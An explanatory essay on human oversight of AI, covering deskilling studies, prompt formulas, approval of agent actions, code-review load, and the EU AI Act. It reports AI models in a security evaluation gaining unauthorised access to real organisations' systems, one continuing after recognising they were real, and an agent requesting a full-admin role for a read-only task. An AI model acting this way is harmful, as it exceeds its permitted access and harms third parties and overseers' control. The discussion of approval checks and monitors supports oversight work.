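Participants who asked about concepts scored about as well as the average participant without AI. But they chose their own approach, so others might not do as well by adopting it. Better or more curious programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and might have scored well anyway. The 86% comes from only two people. A second experiment could assign the approaches at random, for example by having half of the participants ask two questions about any code they receive.

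Such an experiment would need to monitor participants closely. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

The study lasted about an hour, so it could not show how much either group remembered a month later. The participants earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for work. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less when they use AI agents that write whole programs with little human involvement, but they did not test one. The quiz included questions about faulty code, but participants did not have to supervise an AI. Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory experiment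 showed that quiz answers can be a poor guide to how well someone controls a system.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Medicine offers a test of whether people lose a skill they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI system can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

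Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
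|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The doctors apparently had neither learned anything lasting from the boxes nor come to depend on them.

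Sánchez reports that in an earlier Polish study, after doctors began using AI routinely, the share of their unaided examinations that found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the decline might be temporary. A doctor who expects the AI's box to appear may search the screen less actively, then recover the habit when she knows that no box is coming.

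In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. The Norwegian study was large enough to make a lasting loss of that size unlikely. For its experienced doctors, the change in the odds of finding a polyp was plausibly between a 24% drop and a 12% rise. But one study counted adenomas and the other polyps, and neither assigned doctors to AI at random. Other changes at the Polish clinics, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

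The results for the less experienced Norwegians are harder to interpret. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group's last phase also came an average of 17 months after its first, so the extra practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

The programmers and the doctors also differed in how much of the work they still did themselves. The Norwegian doctors still steered the camera and looked at the bowel while the AI was on, so they kept practising nearly everything they would need without it. The programmers who had the assistant write all their code practised very little of what the quiz tested. Kessel and Wickens found a similar difference between people who had steered a cursor and people who had only watched it.

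## Fixed steps for using and checking AI systems

The landlord cannot see inside the AI assistant that sorts his tenants' messages, but he can follow steps that have worked for other people. These cover how to word a request and what to check before the assistant acts.

### Prompt formulas

A *prompt* is the text that a person gives a language model. Suppose the landlord reads that he will get better answers if he says please or ends each prompt with "Let's think step by step". He would use such a formula by rote, much as the tenant uses her card. Finding good wordings is usually called prompt engineering. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defines it as tuning a prompt to one model, task and dataset, often by methods that the engineer "does not attempt to understand". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of these methods, says that models can be extremely sensitive to details with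 no obvious reason to matter.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether polite prompts improve a model's answers. They gave two OpenAI models 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and asked each question 100 times with each wording. One wording began "Please answer" and another began "I order you to answer". The choice between these two made almost no difference over the whole set, but it could make a large difference on single questions. GPT-4o's share of correct answers was 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question and 63 points higher with the other wording on another question, and the researchers could not explain why.

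Someone who tried both wordings on one of those questions would see a large difference and might adopt the better one as a rule, though they could predict almost nothing about the next question from that result.

Another formula, an instruction on how to set out the answer, did help. With it, GPT-4o got about 30% of the questions right on all 100 attempts, compared with about 22% without it. But when 51 correct attempts were enough to pass, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent on questions it could already answer most of the time. That is more useful to someone who asks once and acts on the answer than to someone who asks several times and takes the most common answer.

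A formula can also stop working when the model changes. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on two sets of abstract puzzles but left the newer GPT-4's accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with people's and found that the formula sometimes produced no reasoning at all. A firmer instruction made the model give its reasons first, but its scores then matched people's less closely than they had without the formula. A user would have seen the expected reasons and score, with no sign that the scores had got worse.

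Both studies are old, and many recent models write out their reasoning without being asked. But the problem could recur with any formula. Suppose one raises the landlord's assistant from 80 correct decisions in 100 to 88. The developer then installs a new model that gets 92 right without the formula and 90 with it. The landlord, still using the formula, sees the results improve from 88 to 90 and credits the formula, although the assistant would now get two more decisions right in every 100 without it.

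He could find out by keeping 200 old messages whose right answers he knows and running them through each new model with and without the formula. This test would probably reveal a difference of ten percentage points, but it could easily miss a difference of two.

A prompt formula's entry conditions include the model and task it was tested on, but people who share prompts often leave these out. *PEDAL* (2026) criticizes prompt-sharing websites for treating prompts as interchangeable snippets, separate from the evaluations that would justify using them. It proposes an archive in which every prompt has a permanent identifier, a version history and test results. Users could then see whether anyone had tested a formula on their model, although someone would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

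### Approving an agent's actions

An AI *agent* carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or changing files. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking an action that could do damage. The user needs to read every request but doesn't need to know how the agent works.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the first figure does not prove that people are careless. People may also reject a plan they consider safe because they would prefer another approach.

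Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time.

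The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her employer's database might check requests more carefully. People who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these requests, by default, with an automated check that reviews each action. It had a commercial reason to do so, because agents that do not wait for approval can work longer.

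The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. Using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, so the two seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. Anthropic does not say how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

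Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose how to run their sessions and an AI model graded the harm.

About 62% of users had already changed the procedure at some point, either by turning off the requests altogether or by clicking "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

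As users gain experience, they also shift from approving each action to watching the agent work and stepping in. In an earlier Anthropic study described by Blockchain News, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By the time users had completed 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

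This could be a better use of their attention, since a person who interrupts has presumably noticed something. Some of the increase may reflect the change in method, because someone who approves each action can refuse it without interrupting. The people who reach 750 sessions are also self-selected, and the figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time. That is longer than the half-hour limit on sustained attention that Bainbridge cited.

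### The load on reviewers

Suppose the landlord lets his AI assistant book engineers, order parts and reply to tenants, but only with his approval. It sends him 200 requests a day, and he could divide his time among them in several ways.

| What he does | Requests he reads | Time on each | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request properly | 200 | 1 minute | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Glances at every request | 200 | 5 seconds | About 17 minutes |
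| Reads only those that are hard to undo | 10 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |

He is unlikely to keep up the first for long. The second gives him a record of having approved everything, but little protection. The third seems best, but it depends on someone sorting the requests correctly. If the assistant sorts them, a dangerous request that it classes as routine will never reach him.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a mid-sized software firm, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* that each engineer got accepted. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3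 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46%, and that the rest of the increase came from company-wide trends.

The number of developers also grew, so the company had 3.1 times as many changes to review. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which roughly doubled the load on each.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
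| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI reviewer checked it | About 19% | About 84% |

By rough arithmetic from these figures, people looked at 2.4 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that nobody looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

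He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and a developer was no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the old reviews had caught less than people assumed. These measures also miss faults that surface slowly and code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers learn how their colleagues' code works partly by reviewing it, so the company may end up with fewer people who understand the code, even if every change is sound.

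AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, so the shortage of attention apparently affected all the code. The company was unusually favourable to AI use, with no limits on spending, and the researchers could not randomly assign developers to use it.

Evidence on code review in public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 points lower for changes with traces of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, who presumably run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such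 agents came into use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI went through without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one might expect outsiders to need more checking.

### A test with a false entry condition

Developers also use fixed procedures to test AI systems before releasing them. In one kind of security test, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve hidden information. This test is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers.

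Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that this condition had been false. The prompt told Claude, the company's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In six test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

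Neither company knew about the connection. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the error only because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day.

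Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by checking every possible route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs as the tests ran, or reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. Reading 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have given a reviewer only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six runs. Trying to open an outside website from each test machine beforehand could have found the fault before any harm occurred. That attempt should fail, and if a page loads, the test must not start.

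The models saw signs that the systems were real rather than simulated, and they responded differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified the systems as real in its written reasoning in all four of its runs, but it continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then decided again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three isolated incidents. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept them off the internet.

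Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure in the models' values. That seems fair for the runs where the model had little reason to doubt its instructions, but less so for Opus 4.7. Either way, the people who ran the tests relied on the same false statement as the models.

### What European law asks of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act makes human supervision a legal requirement for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, and some that act as safety components in products such as lifts. Article 14, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can supervise them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

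- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The law requires the supervisor to know the system's capacities and limitations, but not to have a device model. For the landlord's assistant, this is closer to knowing which messages it gets wrong than to knowing what happens inside it. Article 14 also lets the supervisor use judgement and disregard the output in any particular case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires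 the organisation using a high-risk system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

People who have these abilities may not use them. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment could refuse the dangerous command, but 86% approved it. Article 14 does not require supervisors to catch a minimum share of errors, so a company could give them a stop button and a training course without testing whether they notice planted errors.

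Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's web copy, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
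| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that make or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms.

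A tool that assessed tenants' creditworthiness would be high-risk, but the landlord's boiler assistant and most coding agents probably would not be. So Article 14 will not cover most approvals developers give each day.

### Rewriting one approval step

Anthropic describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role that gave full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. Suppose a manager at another firm gets a similar request from an agent that is setting up access for a new accountant. She sees "Assign billing role to accountant. Approve?" on her screen. She knows nothing about roles, and the name sounds right to her.

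The firm could rewrite the step like this:

| Part of the step | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | Finds the written request for this access and confirms that it names this accountant and asks only for permission to read bills |
| Expected result | Writes down what should happen: the accountant can open a bill but cannot change one |
| Independent check | Has a colleague give the role to a spare account on a test copy of the system, then try to open a bill and to change one |
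| Stop rule | If the request is missing, or either attempt has the wrong result, refuses, pauses the agent and phones the security administrator |

She still does not need to understand roles. The colleague would discover that the role allowed changes, even if the agent had described it as read-only. The step would also catch a role that gave no access, a request that named a different employee, and an agent that had started the job unasked. Refusing is safe here because the accountant can wait a day for her access. Under the stop rule, the manager goes to the administrator because an agent that has misunderstood the task might suggest another wrong role.

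These steps would still miss several failures. The role might let the accountant read everyone's salary as well as the bills, and the colleague would not discover this by trying to change a bill. Someone could add a third attempt, to open a file the accountant should not be able to read, but this would cover only the files they thought to test. If the test copy has different settings from the live system, the check could succeed on the copy while the role gives full control on the live system. Someone might give the role more access a month later. The written request could be forged. The manager could also fill in all four lines without doing any of the steps, like the airline captain who answered "Closed" while looking into his bag.

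The step would also take perhaps ten minutes. Applying it to 200 requests a day would take more than 33 hours, so the firm would have to reserve it for the few actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo. An action that the firm wrongly classed as harmless would escape the check. To look for such mistakes, someone could put a few randomly chosen routine approvals through the full step each week.
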